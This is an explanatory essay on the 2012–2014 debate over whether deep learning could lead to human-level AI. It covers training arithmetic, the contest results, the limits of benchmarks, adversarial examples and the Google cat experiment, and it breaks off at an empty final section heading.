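# Whether Deep Learning Could Lead to Human-Level AI: The Debate Around 2013

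## The question and the people who argued it

Deep learning is a method in artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples. The program is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units that each combine numbers from other units and pass on a result. The network is deep when it has several layers of units between the input and the output. In 2012, deep networks won contests in image recognition and drug discovery and reduced the errors of speech recognition software. For the next two years, researchers argued, often in newspapers and magazines, over whether deep learning could lead to human-level AI. Few of them defined the term, which here means a system that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks.

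The leading advocates were Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yann LeCun of New York University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Ng of Stanford. Their best-known critics were Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, and Jeff Hawkins, who had founded Palm Computing and was then building brain-inspired software at Numenta. The two sides disagreed about less than the headlines suggested, and understanding where they differed requires some knowledge of how the networks learn.

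### How a deep network learns

Every connection in a network has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. In the networks Robert Hof described in MIT Technology Review in April 2013, the result lies between 0 and 1. An image-recognition network takes in the brightness values of pixels and might output scores for "car" and "refrigerator". The weights typically start at random, and the network learns by changing them until the scores are right, without anyone writing a rule for what a car looks like.

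One connection, without the curve, is enough to show the arithmetic. If the input is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The right answer, called the target, is 2. The error is the square of the gap between output and target, (1 − 2)² = 1. By calculus, the slope of the error as the weight changes is twice the gap times the input, or 2 × (−1) × 2 = −4. The slope is negative, so the error falls as the weight rises. The program raises the weight by the size of the slope times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output rises from 1 to 1.8, and the error drops from 1 to 0.04. A second step takes the weight to 0.98 and the output to 1.96.

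In a network with more layers, an early weight is harder to correct because it affects the output only through everything that comes after it. Backpropagation is the method of working out how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose the 1 in the example now has to cross a second connection, also with a weight of 1, before it reaches the output. The output is still 1 and the target still 2. For the later weight, the slope is twice the gap times the number arriving there, 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2. For the earlier weight, the program carries the error signal back across the later weight and multiplies it by the original input, which gives 2 × (−1) × 1 × 2 = −4. One backward sweep calculates the slope for every weight in the network, and all the weights can then change at once. Here the later weight becomes 1.2 and the earlier one 0.9, so the output becomes 2 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.16. This slightly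 overshoots the target because the program computed each correction as if the other weight would stay the same. Small steps and many repetitions keep such overshoots under control.

The curve lets later layers build on what earlier ones have found. Without it, two weights in a row do no more than a single weight equal to their product, so extra layers add nothing. In *Deep Learning Comes of Age*, a 2013 article in Communications of the ACM, LeCun said that four to six layers were desirable because they lead from edges to textures, then to parts of objects, and then to whole objects. His own design, the convolutional network, applies the same small feature detectors at every position of an image. A detector that looks at a window of 10 by 10 pixels needs about 100 weights, while a unit connected to the whole picture would need millions. This saving made such networks workable on the computers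 of the 1980s.

All of this is supervised learning, in which somebody has supplied the right answer for each example. These labels are slow and expensive to produce. In unsupervised learning there are no labels, and the network adjusts its weights to capture regularities in the data. Hinton thought this was much closer to what people do, and the data were easy to get. He told the magazine that one could "just take a video camera and wave it at the world". The example that reached the public came from Google. *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (Dean and Ng, 2012) described a network that had processed still frames from YouTube videos for a week. None of the images was labelled as a cat, but the network had come to contain a unit that responded strongly to cats.

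Researchers often combined the two kinds of learning. In pre-training, as they used the word around 2013, the layers learned one after another from unlabelled data, which gave the weights sensible starting values. The whole network then learned its task from a smaller set of labelled examples. John Platt of Microsoft Research said that networks with purely random starting weights had tended to "get lost".

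### Out of favour and back again

Neural networks had raised high hopes before. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, simple networks that learned to sort shapes, and predicted that they would soon greet people by name. But his learning rule did not work on multiple layers. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book which, as MIT Technology Review recounted in 2017, proved that networks without intermediate layers could perform only the most basic functions. Most researchers gave up on neural networks. Backpropagation, which Hinton and others brought to wide notice in 1986, made it possible in principle to train multiple layers, and LeCun used it at Bell Labs to build a system that read handwritten cheques. Others could not repeat that success on different problems because computers were too slow, labelled data was too scarce, and there was no good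 way to set the starting weights. A rival technique without simulated neurons, invented by one of LeCun's Bell Labs colleagues, took over much of the field.

Between 2006 and 2012 those obstacles shrank. In 2006 Hinton published an efficient way to train layers one at a time. Data sets grew, and researchers moved their networks onto graphics processors, which were made for video games but also suit this arithmetic. In Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a Google employee considered this last change the most fundamental. He wrote that for about twenty years the dominant methods could not make good use of faster machines, but that computing power had become the main limit on machine learning.

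It was less clear which of these changes was responsible for the progress. LeCun attributed one wave of excitement to unsupervised learning and another to ordinary supervised training of convolutional networks. The Toronto network that won the 2012 image contest used supervised training. The result that convinced the field therefore owed little to unsupervised learning, which Hinton considered most like human learning, and was poor evidence that machines had begun to learn as people do.

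### The articles and the hirings, 2012 to 2014

The argument reached the general public on November 23, 2012, with John Markoff's New York Times report "Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs". The report ran on the front page, according to *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012), a notice from IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. Steed (2012), in *Recent Developments in Deep Learning*, summarised it for computer scientists as news about software that performs human activities "like seeing, listening and thinking". The evidence in her summary was nearly all about seeing and listening: voice assistants, street addresses read from photographs, and a contest in recognising traffic signs. In the same summary, LeCun called the jump in accuracy "very rare indeed" but made no claim about thought.

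Marcus replied in the New Yorker two days later. He called deep learning important work with immediate practical uses, but wrote that it was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He reprinted the passage in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), adding that, as far as he knew, it was the first place where anybody had denied that deep learning would be a cure-all.

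Meanwhile, companies were hiring. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor well known for forecasting intelligent machines, approached Google's chief executive, Larry Page, in July 2012 about a company he wanted to start, but joined Google as a director of engineering in January 2013 instead. On March 12, the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) announced that Google had bought the start-up of Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who had built the winning image network. The students moved to Google, and Hinton divided his time between the company and the university.

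Hof's article followed in April and opened with Kurzweil. Hof wrote that normally cautious researchers now hoped intelligent machines might "finally escape the pages of science fiction". He also put the dispute in its usual form, writing that "not everyone thinks deep learning can move artificial intelligence toward something rivaling human intelligence." Kurzweil's plans, as Hof reported them, combined deep learning with other methods, though a reader could easily have taken his appointment as a bet that deep learning would get there. He wanted a graphical way to represent the meaning of sentences, and planned to draw on Google's Knowledge Graph, a catalogue of some 700 million topics and the relations among them. Deep learning was to help with the ambiguities of language. On paper, this looks closer to what Marcus had recommended than to a pure neural network.

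In December 2013 Mark Zuckerberg announced at the largest neural-network conference that LeCun would head a new research group at Facebook. The group had 50 researchers within two years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015). Ng, who had helped set up the Google Brain project in 2011, left for the Chinese search company Baidu in May 2014. Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on a new laboratory and development office in Silicon Valley, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014).

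These hirings are weak evidence that deep learning could lead to human-level AI, because the companies had more immediate reasons to make them. Google's new speech system made up to 25 percent fewer errors, and Baidu was using neural networks to choose advertisements that people clicked on more often. The hirings also gave most of the leading advocates an employer with an interest in the outcome. The critics had interests too, since Hawkins was developing a rival technology and Marcus had started an AI company by 2015.

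### Four positions

Hinton, Ng and Bengio held that deep learning was the route to human-level AI, given larger networks and better algorithms. Hinton reasoned that the brain was the only method known to work, so something like it had to work in the long run. Dean and Ng noted that their network had about a billion connections and an adult brain has around 100 trillion, though they warned that the comparison was very rough. Bengio argued that the alternative had failed, writing in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* that attempts to give computers intelligence by organising facts in elaborate databases had met with little success.

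Marcus saw deep learning as one component among several. He argued that it had no obvious way to draw logical inferences or represent causes, so a complete system would also need other techniques, above all symbol manipulation. This means computing with explicit variables, rules and relations, as logic and ordinary programs do. Marcus (2018) restated the case at greater length in *Deep Learning* and still did not propose abandoning the method.

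Hawkins objected that the networks left out too much of the brain, especially how it handles sequences in time. "Google's attitude is: lots of data makes up for everything," he told Hof.

A fourth view was that deep learning's successes were useful engineering but showed little about general intelligence. This view had no single leading advocate in 2013. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, came close to it in 2015 when he said that sorting pixels and sound waves into categories is very different from the logic and planning that conversation needs. The field's history lent the view some support, since LeCun's cheque reader had also been a real success but led to very little else for more than a decade.

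Hinton and Hawkins disagreed less than it appears, since both took the brain as the model and differed over how much of it to copy. The dispute between Marcus and the advocates of deep learning is harder to define, because nobody on Hinton's side claimed that the networks of 2012 would be enough without changes, and "better algorithms" could mean many things. In 2018 Bengio said that he wanted to build on deep learning and extend it to reasoning and to learning about causes. Marcus read this as movement toward his own position; by his account, LeCun's response to him was deeply negative. Marcus had himself argued in a 2001 book that one could in principle build the basic operations of symbol manipulation out of neuron-like units. If that is true, a network that learned by itself to handle variables and rules would give both sides grounds to claim that they had been right. The two sides did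 disagree about whether such abilities would emerge from training or engineers would have to build them in.

### What "human-level" meant, and three claims in one

None of these writers worked from a formal definition of human-level AI. Hof wrote of "something rivaling human intelligence" and of machines that "we all agree can think for themselves". Kurzweil wanted a computer that could understand language and then make inferences and decisions on its own. Platt meant something much narrower. When he said that nobody knew how much data it would take "to reach human performance", he was talking about systems for images and speech. A program that beats people at reading traffic signs on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) has reached human level in that sense, but it may be able to do nothing else.

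The philosopher Samir Chopra, replying to Marcus in *Artificial Intelligence and Real Understanding* (2014), complained of a cycle he had seen too often: enthusiasts announce that a machine has passed some landmark, critics answer that the landmark was never especially hard, and the enthusiasts accuse them of moving the goalposts. Both sides can be sincere. If nobody has said beforehand what would count as human-level AI, critics can add new requirements and enthusiasts can treat each test as decisive.

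Press coverage also tended to combine three claims that need different evidence. One is that the method would keep improving as networks, data and computers grew, which hardly anyone denied outright. Hinton's boldest prediction in Communications of the ACM, that hand-engineered systems "will never catch up again", belongs with this claim because it concerns which technique would perform best within machine learning. Someone could accept that prediction and still agree with Marcus.

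Marcus was attacking the much stronger claim that deep learning alone would be enough. Falling error rates support that claim only if the methods that work on pictures and sounds also work for reasoning and language, which he and Etzioni doubted. Evidence on this point has to come from tests of reasoning and language.

The claim that human-level AI was near needs the most support, because it requires a view of both what was still missing and how fast the missing parts would arrive. The technology journalists of 2013 were often more careful about this than their opening paragraphs suggested. Hof thought machines that think for themselves were "years, perhaps decades" away, "if ever". LeCun was still saying decades in 2017 (Castellanos, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

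Researchers as well as journalists ran these claims together. Marcus blamed both in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, published in The Gradient, and cited a 2015 Guardian interview with Hinton under a headline about Google coming closer to machines with "human-like intelligence". Much of what he objected to was the newspaper's paraphrase. Ng was a better example. He suggested in 2016 that AI could "now or in the near future" do any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. This is far less than human-level AI in the full sense, but within the one-second limit Ng was asserting both that the method was enough and that the time was close.

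The old camps no longer describe these people well. Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned that increasingly powerful AI systems were becoming dangerous, TechSpot reported. LeCun has left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to launch a start-up. In a January 2026 Financial Times interview, cited in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, he spoke of the limits of large language models, the deep networks trained on vast amounts of text that most people now mean by AI. In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus complained that LeCun had been inconsistent about these models and was getting credit for ideas that were not his. Still, large language models are only one kind of system that can be built with deep learning, so doubting that they lead to human-level AI is a narrower position than the one Marcus took in 2012.

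## Recognition contests and what winning them showed

Both sides agreed that deep networks had won contests, but they disagreed about what the wins meant. Four results came up repeatedly: the ImageNet image contest, a drop in speech recognition errors, a test on German traffic signs, and a competition run by the drug company Merck. ImageNet is the best documented of the four and did the most to change researchers' minds.

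### The ImageNet network

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs from the web. Paid online workers sorted them into roughly 22,000 categories, of which the yearly contest used 1,000. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled images, then used them to classify 150,000 images whose labels the organisers withheld. A program could make five guesses for each image. Top-5 error is the percentage of images for which the right label was not among the five.

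Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 15.3 percent. The runner-up had 26.2 percent, so the Toronto network made about 42 percent fewer errors. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, also gives results for the 2010 edition of the contest. The network's top-5 error there was 17.0 percent, but its first guess was wrong 37.5 percent of the time.

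It was a convolutional network, which slides small detectors across an image. For example, a detector with two weights, −1 and 1, can find the edge in a row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. On the first two pixels it gives −1 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 0. Sliding it along one pixel at a time gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the 1 marks where dark meets bright. If the edge moves, the 1 moves with it, so the network does not have to learn to detect edges separately at each position.

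The first layer of the Toronto network had 96 detectors, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which required 363 weights. The detectors were learned in training rather than designed by hand. Each of the next four layers applied its own detectors to the output of the layer before it. After three of these five layers, the network kept only the largest output in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, a step called pooling, so that a small shift in a feature's position would have little effect on later layers. Three final layers, in which every unit was connected to every unit in the layer before, turned the result into scores for the 1,000 categories. The whole network had 60 million weights.

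Earlier networks mostly passed each unit's total through an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends, so the slopes that backpropagation needs become tiny there. The Toronto team instead used max(0, x), which turns a negative total into 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. Such networks trained several times faster, though training still took between five and six days on two graphics processors.

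The larger worry was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images instead of learning what they have in common. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights, which left plenty of room for memorising. One remedy was dropout, in which the program switched off each unit in two of the large final layers with a probability of one half each time the network processed a training image. Because any unit could be missing, training favoured features that were useful in combination with many others. At test time all the units were on, and the program halved their outputs because about twice as many were contributing as during training. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

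The team also trained on altered copies of the images. It cropped each picture at slightly different positions and mirrored the crops, which by its own count made the training set 2,048 times larger. It varied the colour and intensity of the light as well.

### Speech, traffic signs and molecules

In speech recognition, deep networks replaced one part of an existing system. Since the late 1970s, recognisers had relied on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states (roughly, fragments of sounds) and calculate which chain best explains a recording. The new systems used a deep network to estimate which state each short slice of sound belonged to, and still used the Markov model to find the best chain. Language Log's *Speech-to-speech translation* cites a 2012 paper by Dahl and colleagues in which such a hybrid raised the share of completely correct sentences, in a set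 of spoken business searches, from 63.8 to 69.6 percent. This was a large gain for the field, where new algorithms often improved results by only a few tenths of a percent.

Other groups found larger gains. Hinton and colleagues from four research groups published an account of the speech work in 2012. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) counted this work among the breakthroughs in speech and object recognition that had cut error rates on difficult benchmarks by 30 to 50 percent.

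The speech result that reached the newspapers was a demonstration by Rick Rashid, who ran Microsoft's research division, during a talk in Tianjin, China, on October 25, 2012. He spoke to about 2,000 people, mostly students. Software transcribed his English, translated it into Chinese and spoke the translation in an imitation of his voice. Press reports disagree about the transcription's accuracy. Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, gave an error rate of one word in seven or eight, about 13 or 14 percent, while MIT Technology Review gave 7 percent.

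Microsoft's account supports Markoff. In *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology*, Rashid wrote that the best earlier systems got 20 to 25 percent of words wrong on arbitrary speech, and that the new method had cut errors by over 30 percent, to one word in seven or eight. He was describing the technology in general and gave no count for the talk. Language Magazine (2012) also cited Rashid but put the new rate at about 14 to 18 percent, which is what a cut of exactly 30 percent would give. The figure of 7 percent does not appear in his account, and its origin is unclear. It may be a misreading of "one word in 7", or somebody may have counted the errors in the talk, where a prepared speaker could expect better results than usual.

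Rashid's talk is weaker evidence than either number suggests. According to Microsoft's *breakthroughs in translating speech from our research teams* (2012), the company had customised the translation software to fit the talk's content. Language Log warned that demonstrations are generally "scripted and rehearsed exercises" and called this one an evolutionary step that combined three gradually improving technologies.

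In 2011, a program from the Swiss AI Lab in Lugano beat people at recognising traffic signs. Markoff reported that it identified 99.46 percent of the images in a database of German signs, while 32 human participants averaged 98.84 percent and the best of them scored 99.22. The program made about 30 percent fewer errors than the best participant and less than half as many as the average one. This was a real victory, but the task was very favourable because traffic signs come in a limited number of designs, which were made for people to tell apart at a glance. A program can also identify them without any understanding of what they are for.

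Merck's contest was less like anything people do by eye. Entrants received 15 data files, each describing the chemical structure of thousands of molecules, and had to predict which molecules were most likely to be effective drugs. Hinton's students entered at the last minute, used no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets, and won. Anthony Goldbloom, whose company Kaggle ran the competition, called the result "really breathtaking" because nobody would have expected deep learning to win on that data set.

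Neither Markoff nor MIT Technology Review gave the team's score or its lead over the runner-up, so their reports show that a deep network could win at chemistry, but not by how much. Firmer evidence came in 2015, when Merck's own scientists reported that deep networks predicted the activity of compounds better than random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on most of the company data sets they tried.

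### What a contest measures

The organisers of such contests collect examples, hold some back, and count how often a program gives the right answer on those. The score estimates the probability that the program will be right about a new example from the same source. A high score is good evidence that the program has learned something beyond the training examples, but it is a poor guide to how the program will do on examples from elsewhere. The ImageNet test images came from the web in the same way as the training images, so 15.3 percent estimates the error rate on more pictures of that kind, with the same 1,000 possible answers.

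Even within those limits, a score can mislead. Bengio and two colleagues organised three contests in 2013, and *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) reported that one ended in a three-way tie at 100 percent. The task was to decide which of two sets of words described an image. The perfect scores reflected a flaw in the test. The wrong description for one image was always the right description for another, so a contestant could treat the whole test as a puzzle in which every description had to go to exactly one image. One of the winners found that even a classifier with low accuracy got everything right when combined with a standard matching algorithm. In the same contest, somebody labelled the entire public test set by hand within days of the launch.

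In another of the three contests, programs had to name the emotion on a face, choosing from seven. Yichuan Tang won with a convolutional network that was right 71.2 percent of the time. The best entry with hand-designed features reached 67.5 percent, a difference that Goodfellow and colleagues described as "not extreme". Human accuracy on the same images was about 65 percent, give or take 5, so several programs scored above the human figure. A set of convolutional networks in which only the final layer was trained also did, with a combined score of 65.5 percent. It would be odd to conclude that these networks understood faces as well as people do, because the images were small, grey and hard to read, which made human accuracy an easy standard to meet.

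Any claim of human-level ability that rests on a benchmark should be treated with caution. In 2013, after the ImageNet victory, deep learning's leading advocates included Bengio, who wrote that machines recognised handwritten digits at roughly human level, with an error of 0.27 percent on the standard test. He added that this was "far from true" of general object recognition, scene understanding, speech recognition or natural language.

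In 2015 a team at Microsoft reported a top-5 error of 4.94 percent on ImageNet, slightly below an estimate of 5.1 percent for a person. That result met the standard of anyone who had treated ImageNet as the test of human-level vision in 2013. But part of the difficulty for people is remembering 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, which is easy for a machine. The comparison shows that networks became extremely good at the contest, but it does not show that they see as people do, because two systems can have the same error rate and make entirely different errors.

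### Was recognition a first step?

Even if the contest scores are taken at face value, they don't show whether deep learning could lead to human-level AI. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that AI researchers treated limited early successes as first steps toward full intelligence, although calling something a first step assumes that the last step is possible. He called this the first step fallacy. In 2012 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus repeated the complaint, comparing such researchers to somebody who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by continuing. He warned that they might face a serious problem nobody had noticed. Dreyfus was not writing about deep learning, but Marcus made nearly the same point about Hinton's networks in the New Yorker that November. He wrote that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that a better ladder would not necessarily reach the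 moon.

No error rate on ImageNet, however low, implies that a machine can plan a journey or follow an argument. It is harder to say how much this should lower anyone's confidence that deep learning could lead to human-level AI. Marcus's comparison with a ladder to the moon is persuasive because everybody knows how far away the moon is and what ladders can do. Nobody knew as much about neural networks and reasoning, so the comparison expresses his doubt without giving a reason for it. He based that doubt on what he thought the networks could not represent.

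One method's wins in unrelated fields, achieved with little expert knowledge, supported the advocates' case better than falling error rates did. Photographs, sounds and molecules have almost nothing in common, so a single learning procedure that beats the specialists in all of them is less likely to be a trick that happens to suit one kind of data. Experts' past misjudgments also helped the advocates' case. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers had wrongly assumed that nobody would ever solve object classification just by showing labelled pictures to a network.

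"Little expert knowledge" is an exaggeration for ImageNet, however. The paper's main text explains that even a data set as large as ImageNet is not enough, so the model needs "lots of prior knowledge", although the prologue describes a network that gets all of its knowledge from the training data. Convolution builds in some of this prior knowledge, namely the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one place is worth detecting in another. The programmers supplied more through the mirrored and recoloured copies, since they knew that a leopard facing left is still a leopard. This is far less knowledge than earlier vision systems needed, but it is specific to images and would be useless for molecules.

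The third of the 2013 contests came closer to a fair test, because its organisers hid what the data were. They took pictures of house numbers, scrambled the pixels by multiplying them by a random matrix, and supplied only 1,000 labelled examples along with 130,000 unlabelled ones. They wanted partly to answer the common criticism that deep learning was an art that only worked in the hands of an expert. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that 75 of the 218 teams beat the organisers' best baseline, a three-layer neural network. The winner, which scored 70.2 percent, combined a simple method of learning features with random forests and support vector machines, an older technique. The contest had too few labels to show deep learning at its best, but it does suggest that some of the expertise had moved from knowledge of the subject to knowledge of how to set up the network.

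Although these contests covered many subjects, every task required a program to take an input of a fixed kind and produce a label or a score, and people had supplied thousands of correct answers beforehand. This limit matters more for human-level AI than the breadth does. Each network was also separate, so the one that recognised traffic signs was no use for chemistry. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton themselves claimed only that learning beats programming for complicated tasks that involve combining "many different, noisy cues". That description fits recognising a leopard, but the two sides disagreed about whether it also fits proving a theorem.

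The contest wins showed that deep learning's success was not a series of special cases, but they did not settle the first-step objection for tasks of a different form. The ladder comparison was a sound warning about what could be inferred from the evidence of 2012. Anyone who read it as a prediction that the method would stop at recognition has been proved wrong, since deep networks have gone well beyond recognition, most obviously in large language models.

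### Images that fool the networks

The most awkward evidence about the winning networks came in December 2013 from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked how little an image has to change before a network mislabels it. One of those colleagues, Sutskever, had helped build the ImageNet winner.

They treated an image x as a list of m pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Let f(x) be the label that the network gives the image, let l be some wrong label, and let r be a list of small amounts to add to the pixels. The task is then to

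minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first condition requires the network to give the wrong label, and the second keeps every pixel within the range of a real image. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the team minimised a weighted sum, c|r| + loss(x + r, l). The loss is small when the network favours the wrong label, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. The team tried different values of c, looking for a small change that still produced the wrong label.

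The procedure is similar to training, in which the program works out how the error depends on the weights and adjusts them. Here, though, the weights stayed fixed and the program adjusted the pixels.

For every network they studied and every image they tried, the team found a slight change to the pixels that made the network misclassify the image. They printed randomly chosen photographs that the ImageNet network had classified correctly but labelled "ostrich" after the change. Over 64 examples, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and hardly visible to people. The team called such images adversarial examples. They also found them for the large Google network that had learned from YouTube frames. A classifier built on top of that network recognised photographs of cars but failed to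 recognise nearly identical ones.

Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes, which are small changes in particular directions. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. When the team instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole brightness range, people could barely read the digits, but the network still got 51 percent of them right.

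Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each network simply has its own accidental weak spots. They split 60,000 digit images into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layout as A but learned from the second half. The team then altered test images to fool A and gave them to all three networks. The table shows the percentage of these images that each network got wrong.

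| Test images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered to fool A (average size about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same alteration, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The errors transferred, but less than the paper's abstract might suggest. The smallest change that made A misclassify an image raised C's error rate only from about 2 to 6 percent. Enlarging the change made C fail on 43 percent of the images, while random noise of the same size made almost no difference. Networks with different training data evidently share some weaknesses. However, these were small networks without convolution, and the team had only early impressions that convolutional networks might behave similarly.

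Adversarial examples may arise partly because a small change to the input can grow as it passes through the layers. For each layer of the ImageNet network, the team calculated an upper bound on how much it could magnify a difference between two inputs. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying all eight gives a bound of about 790,000 for the whole network. A bound this large does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would have ruled them out.

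In the digit experiments, a simple linear classifier with no hidden layers was about as easy to fool as the deep networks, requiring an average change of 0.062 against 0.058 and 0.065, which suggests that the weakness was not specific to deep learning. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) makes the same point and concludes that machine learning classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the right label.

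Szegedy and colleagues suggested an explanation for why a network could do so well on new images yet fail on adversarial examples, which look the same. These examples might be extremely rare and still lie close to virtually every ordinary image, much as there is a fraction arbitrarily close to any point on a line, although a point picked at random will almost never be one. The researchers admitted that they did not know how common adversarial examples were. If their suggestion is right, a contest could never have revealed the problem, because its test images come from the ordinary source, where adversarial examples hardly ever occur, and a program can be wrong about all of them without lowering its score.

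The same paper also cast doubt on a popular way of showing that networks had learned concepts, which was to pick one unit and look at the images that activated it most. This method had made the Google network's cat unit famous. When the team applied it to single units in a digit network and in the ImageNet network, the images for each unit shared a theme, such as a round stroke at the top of a digit. But random mixtures of many units gave themes that looked just as meaningful. The information seemed to be in the layer as a whole, and a unit with a recognisable preference was weaker evidence of a concept than it had appeared.

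This is strong evidence that the networks of 2013 did not recognise objects as people do. A person sees a bus in both pictures, so the network must have been telling buses from ostriches by something that can change while the visible bus stays the same. The networks may still have learned something real about objects, since memorisation would not explain their success on new photographs. People may also have blind spots of their own, but no one can run the same search on a human brain, because that would require knowing the strength of all its connections. The sceptics could fairly claim that a network can score near human level while working very differently from a person, but not that this proved a limit on what deep learning might achieve.

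Training on adversarial examples showed early promise as a remedy. By continually mixing them into the training data, Szegedy and colleagues got a small digit-recognition network below 1.2 percent error on ordinary test images, compared with about 1.3 percent using dropout. Finding new examples was too slow for this to be practical on a large scale. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reported that nobody had yet built a model that resisted adversarial examples and kept the best accuracy on normal images.

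Researchers have since published a long series of attacks and defences, but the problem persisted after networks reached human-level scores on ImageNet. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with a picture of a panda that a network classifies correctly and a second picture that looks identical to a person but that the network misclassifies.

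## Experiments on whether bigger networks keep improving

In November 2012 Hinton told Markoff that deep learning "scales beautifully" and that "you just need to keep making it bigger and faster" for it to improve. He was talking about computing power, especially graphics processors. If he was right, that year's contest wins were part of a trend that anyone with enough hardware could continue. Researchers use "scaling" to mean increasing a network's size, its training data and the computation used to train it.

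Hinton did not say how much a network would improve with each increase. A method that got slightly better every time its cost rose tenfold would fit his description, but it could become unaffordable long before it reached human-level AI. Ng, whose team had just trained one of the largest networks in the world, was more doubtful. In *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, Markoff (2012) reported Ng as saying that it would be fantastic if current algorithms only had to run on a larger scale, but that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet".

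### The Google cat experiment

Ng's caution accompanied the experiment that did most to draw attention to network size. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled pictures. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and shrank it to 200 by 200 pixels.

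Their network was an autoencoder, which learns by trying to reproduce its own input. Its output is compared with the original picture, so training needs no labels. The network had nine layers, made up of a three-layer block repeated three times. In the first layer of the bottom block, each unit computed a weighted sum of the values in an 18-by-18-pixel window. Each unit in the next layer pooled a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of those results by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The third layer evened out differences in contrast.

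For each block, training looked for weights that made the following quantity small, added up over all the images x:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

The weights W₁ turn the image into a code and the weights W₂ turn the code back into an image, so the first part measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second part adds up the outputs of the pooling units. Hⱼ holds the fixed weights of pooling unit j, ε is a tiny constant, and λ, which the team set to 0.1, controls how much the second part counts.

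To illustrate the second part, suppose two features respond to an image with strengths 3 and 4. They add 3 + 4 = 7 to the sum if they belong to different pools, but only √(3² + 4²) = 5 if they share one. Training therefore tends to put features that respond to the same images into the same pool, and the pooling unit comes to respond to several variants of one thing.

The network had a billion weights, about a hundred times as many as the other large networks that Le and colleagues knew of, partly because it was not convolutional, so each position in the image had its own detectors. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16 processor cores each. Dean and Ng's blog post mentioned a week, which seems to have been a loose description. Each copy of the network occupied 169 machines. The team ran five copies, each on a fifth of the data, and the copies sent their corrections to shared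 servers without waiting for one another.

The team then used labels to find a face detector. They collected 37,000 test images, 13,026 of which showed faces, and recorded how strongly every unit responded to each image. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, counting an image as a face if the response exceeded the threshold, and kept the most accurate threshold. The best unit was right 81.7 percent of the time. Answering "not a face" every time would have scored 64.8 percent, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74 percent.

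Choosing the best unit on the same images used to measure its accuracy inflates the result, but not by much. The best unit in an untrained network, chosen in the same way, reached only 67 percent. In a more informative control, the team removed every training image in which ordinary face-detection software found a face. The best unit's accuracy dropped to 72.5 percent, so the network had evidently learned about faces from seeing them.

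The famous cat unit was less impressive. It classified 74.8 percent of the test images correctly, where guessing would again have given 64.8 percent. This was still a striking result for a network trained without labels, but the unit was far from a reliable cat detector.

### What the press got wrong

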